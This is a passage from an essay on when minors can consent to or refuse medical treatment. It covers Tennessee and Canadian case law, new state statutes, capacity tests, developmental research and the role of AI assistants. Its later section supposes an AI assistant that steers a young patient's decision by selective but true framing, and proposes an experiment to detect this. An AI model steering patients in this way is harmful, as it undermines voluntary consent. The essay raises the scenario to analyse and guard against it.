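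Tennessee courts use a "Rule of Sevens" as a starting point. Day on Torts' *Tennessee’s “Rule of Sevens” Applied to Dismiss Case* describes how it works when a child is accused of negligence, and *Cardwell* used the same ages for consent:

| Age | Starting assumption |
|---|---|
| Under 7 | No capacity |
| 7 to 13 | No capacity, unless evidence shows otherwise |
| 14 to adulthood | Capacity, unless evidence shows otherwise |

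Cardwell's consent gave the osteopath permission to treat her, but it could not correct his diagnosis. She had told him what the specialists thought and could hardly have known who was right. Requiring patients to consent and requiring practitioners to be competent protect patients from different things, so even a patient with perfect judgement needs a competent surgeon, whether human or machine.

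The American Law Institute's *Medical Decisionmaking by Minors* (2019) would ignore much of the evidence about Cardwell's character. Its example is a 16-year-old who loses her schoolbooks and hands in homework late but fully understands a medical procedure and its alternatives. Under the draft, she can consent to the procedure, since nobody would question an adult's consent because the adult was untidy. The draft is tentative, and it relied partly on abortion rulings that the Supreme Court has since overturned.

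### Refusing a blood transfusion in Manitoba

Refusing treatment is harder. In the Supreme Court of Canada's *A.C. v. Manitoba (Director of Child and Family Services)* (2009), a girl aged 14 years and 10 months was bleeding internally from Crohn's disease. She was a devout Jehovah's Witness and had signed a document refusing blood in any circumstances. Her doctor thought the bleeding put her health, and perhaps her life, at serious risk. A judge ordered a transfusion.

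Manitoba's law let patients aged 16 or over decide on their own treatment unless they did not understand the decision or its consequences. For younger patients, a judge could order whatever treatment was in their best interests. The Supreme Court upheld the law, but only by interpreting it to let younger patients try to prove their maturity. Judges must give more weight to a patient's views the more mature the patient is, and must examine that maturity more closely when the likely consequences are more serious. They should consider whether the patient's views are stable and truly their own, and how family, friends and illness affect the patient's independence.

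The girl still lost, and Harmon describes her in *Body Blow* as a mature minor forced by law to accept treatment. The Hospitalist mentions a similar limit in the case of a 16-year-old with anorexia who had to accept tube feeding against her will.

Minors can accept treatment more easily than refuse it, partly because of the mature-minor rule's purpose. The American Law Institute writes that the rule is mainly meant to help minors get routine, beneficial treatment without parental consent. That purpose gives little support to a minor who wants to refuse treatment.

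### Tennessee and Alabama give parents more control

Some states have since restricted minors' power to consent. A 2023 Tennessee statute prohibits vaccinating a minor without a parent's or guardian's informed consent, except in listed cases, such as when the minor is emancipated. A provider who breaks this rule can lose their licence. The statute describes *Cardwell* as a ruling about lawsuits that left the general rule of parental consent in place. A 2024 Tennessee law requires a parent's consent for most other treatment too.

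Alabama raised its age of medical consent from 14 to 16 on 1 October 2025, according to the state medical board's notice *Medical Age of Consent in Alabama Raised Effective Oct. 1* (ALBME, 2025). Birmingham Medical News' *New Alabama Law Raises Age of Medical Consent from 14 to 16* (2025) lists many exceptions. Younger patients can consent if, for example, they are married, have finished high school, want to prevent pregnancy or need treatment for a sexually transmitted infection. Parents can see most of a child's medical records until the child is 19, even when the child alone consented to the treatment.

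These exceptions probably exist because teenagers may avoid treatment for some conditions if a parent has to know. Capacity alone would hardly explain them, since a 15-year-old with an infection understands medicine no better than one with a sore knee. Both states also justify their laws by parents' rights. That argument doesn't depend on whether the teenager understands, so it would still apply if an AI system explained vaccines very well to a 15-year-old.

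### The four tests of capacity

Doctors and courts commonly assess capacity with four tests. Suppose a surgeon offers a 13-year-old footballer an operation on a torn knee ligament.

| Test | What the patient must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Expressing a choice | Say whether they want the operation |
| Understanding | Explain what the surgeon will do and what the risks are |
| Reasoning | Compare the operation with physiotherapy and give reasons for preferring one |
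| Appreciation | Recognise that the risks apply to them, and what months without football would be like |

The abilities behind these tests develop at different ages. *Medical decision-making in children and adolescents* (Grootens-Wiegers, Hein and colleagues, 2017) reports that children have a reasonable command of language from about five, and that their recall approaches an adult's at 10 to 12. Reasoning improves markedly between 8 and 11. Appreciation is the strictest test because it requires abstract thought about one's own future.

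*Informed consent instead of assent is appropriate in children* (Hein, De Vries and colleagues, 2015) discusses a study in which researchers interviewed 161 young patients about taking part in medical research, using a structured interview based on the four tests. Children aged 11.2 or over were generally competent to consent, and those aged 9.6 or under generally were not. Age predicted competence best, followed by intelligence. The researchers recommend asking for both the child's and the parents' consent from the age of 12.

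These ages are less exact than they look, because the researchers checked the interview against experts' opinions, and experts disagree. *Feasibility of an Assessment Tool for Children's Competence to Consent* (Hein, Troost and colleagues, 2015), a pilot study of genetic testing for heart disease, found that all three experts agreed on only 8 of 17 children. The interview rated 16 of the children competent, while the experts rated 12 competent. Those who passed the interview included a six-year-old girl whom all three experts had judged incompetent. The pilot was tiny, but it suggests that a structured interview can pass children who aren't competent to consent.

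### Calm decisions and heated ones

The decision to join a research study is also unusually calm, since families have time to ask questions and talk it over. Hein and colleagues warn that treatment decisions may be more emotional, especially when time is short or the risks are serious.

Grace Icenogle and colleagues measured this difference in 2019 among 5,227 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries. Abilities needed for calm reasoning, such as memory, reached adult levels at about 16, but self-restraint in exciting or emotional situations did not until after 18. The researchers concluded that the law could reasonably set a lower age for calm decisions than for those that depend on self-restraint. The age of 16 is consistent with Hein and colleagues' 11.2, because a child may reason well enough for a particular decision long before their reasoning stops improving.

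Grootens-Wiegers and colleagues illustrate the gap with a girl called Elsa, who has type 1 diabetes. At 10 she could adjust her own insulin pump with little supervision. At secondary school she stopped measuring her blood sugar and often took the pump off. She was in intensive care at 14, and again at 16 after drinking heavily. In the doctor's office she was friendly and remorseful and promised to do better. She would probably have passed a capacity interview there at any of these ages, because she knew what to do but lacked the self-control to do it.

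AI could turn some calm decisions into heated ones. A teenager who needs an appointment with a broker has days to change their mind, but one with an AI broker could bet their savings on a falling share at midnight while friends urge them on. A compulsory one-day wait would restore some of that time and might also help adults.

### Should a riskier decision require more capacity?

The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argued in *Deciding for Others* (1989) that the riskier a choice is, the more capacity a person should need to make it. A patient would need little capacity to accept a safe treatment that could save their life, but a great deal to refuse it.

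The main objection is that a patient could then be competent to say yes but not to say no to the same operation. If so, doctors will respect the patient's choice only when they agree with it. Hein and colleagues cite some evidence for this worry from a study in which doctors and researchers tended to judge a child competent when the child's decision matched their own view of the child's interests.

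Part of the objection disappears if risk changes how sure we must be of the patient's capacity, and not how much capacity the patient needs. Let p be the probability that the patient has capacity. Let H be the harm of following the decision of someone who lacks it, and A the harm of overriding someone who has it. Following the decision is better if

p > H ÷ (H + A)

If following a mistaken refusal would be as harmful as overriding a competent one, the assessor needs only to find that capacity is more likely than not. If it would be 19 times worse, the assessor needs to be 95% sure. The patient takes the same test in both cases, but the assessor needs stronger evidence of a pass in the second. This resembles the closer scrutiny that the Supreme Court of Canada required for graver decisions.

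Someone still has to put values on H and A. To a devout Jehovah's Witness, a forced transfusion may be among the worst things a doctor could do, so A is large too. A doctor who ignores this will set the threshold too high. To reduce bias, one person could assess the patient's understanding, reasoning and appreciation before anyone asks what the patient has chosen.

It is also unclear whether children find risky decisions harder. Hein and colleagues reported that neither risk nor complexity predicted which children were competent. But all those children were deciding whether to take part in research, so the result may not apply when refusing treatment could kill the child.

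### Does AI explain the choice or steer it?

An AI system could help more people pass the four tests. It can explain an operation in simple words, translate the explanation and answer the same question repeatedly. In 2024 Rohaid Ali and colleagues used GPT-4 to rewrite surgical consent forms at about the reading level of a 13- or 14-year-old. Hein and colleagues suggest that good information may partly explain why children can make competent decisions, and Grootens-Wiegers and colleagues recommend supporting adolescents when they decide.

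A child can rely on help and still give valid consent, because the *Gillick* test is whether they understand the treatment, not whether they could have worked it out alone. But the understanding has to be the child's own. A clinic could check this by switching the assistant off and asking the patient to explain the options, the risks and the reasons for their choice. This would identify patients who, like some students in the earlier trials, had done well with AI but learned little from it.

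A minor's consent must be voluntary, even if she understands what she is agreeing to. The American Law Institute gives the example of Elena, a 17-year-old who understands an abortion procedure but agrees to it only because her boyfriend threatens to leave her. Her consent is invalid. The draft refers to undue influence "by another person", which may not cover software. Yet software can be persuasive, as Jones and colleagues showed in experiments with an assistant that was always wrong.

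A capacity interview could easily miss this kind of influence. An assistant might describe an operation accurately but mention the success rate first and the painful recovery last. The 13-year-old footballer could then pass all four tests and still have chosen the option that the description favoured.

A randomised experiment could distinguish explaining from steering. Researchers would give some patients an assistant designed to favour surgery and others one designed to favour physiotherapy, and both assistants would make only true statements. Suppose the two groups understand the options equally well, but 70% of patients choose surgery in the first group and 40% in the second. The assistant's slant would have changed the choice of 30 patients in every 100 without reducing their understanding. Human doctors steer patients too, so a fair standard would compare an assistant with doctors rather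 than with perfect neutrality.

Asking for a parent's consent as well as the child's gives some protection, since a parent may notice pressure that a teenager misses. But parents can be steered too, and their involvement may stop a teenager from seeking contraception. For such decisions, a nurse with no stake in the outcome could talk to the patient alone.

### Skill, judgement and exploitation

Age limits that look alike can exist for quite different reasons, and AI affects each reason differently. The table lists what seem to be the main ones.

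| What the age limit restricts | Main ground | Effect of AI doing the skilled work |
|---|---|---|
| Driving a car | Skill and self-restraint | Removes the need for skill if the car never hands over control |
| Riding alone in a driverless car | Judgement when something goes wrong | Little, unless remote staff can help |
| Consenting to routine treatment | Calm judgement | Good explanations may help younger patients qualify |
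| Refusing life-saving treatment | Judgement, with strong evidence of it | Better explanations, but steering could be fatal |
| Making a binding contract | Protection from exploitation and rashness | Stronger case for the limit if AI makes sellers more persuasive |
| Trading shares or gambling | Self-restraint and protection from exploitation | Stronger case for the limit if AI makes impulsive bets easier |
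| Having a vaccination without a parent (Tennessee) | Parents' authority | None |

Skill is the main reason for the age limit in only one of these cases, driving. Young drivers' crashes also reflect immaturity, so a good driving system solves only part of the problem.

A 15-year-old in England may be able to consent to an operation but usually cannot make a binding contract for a car, even though the operation is the more serious decision. The risk of exploitation explains the difference. The surgeon normally has a duty to act in the patient's interests, while the car dealer gains from a bad bargain. Medical law can rely on a child's judgement partly because it also regulates the adult who gives the advice.

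A company that earned a fee for each prescription its AI system issued would be closer to the car dealer. Its patients might understand the treatment and still need the protection the law gives young customers. For a teenager, that could mean a right to cancel a subscription to the service, but nobody can cancel an operation after it has happened. The company would therefore need to owe the patient a duty of loyalty before treatment begins, which would include telling the patient how it makes money.
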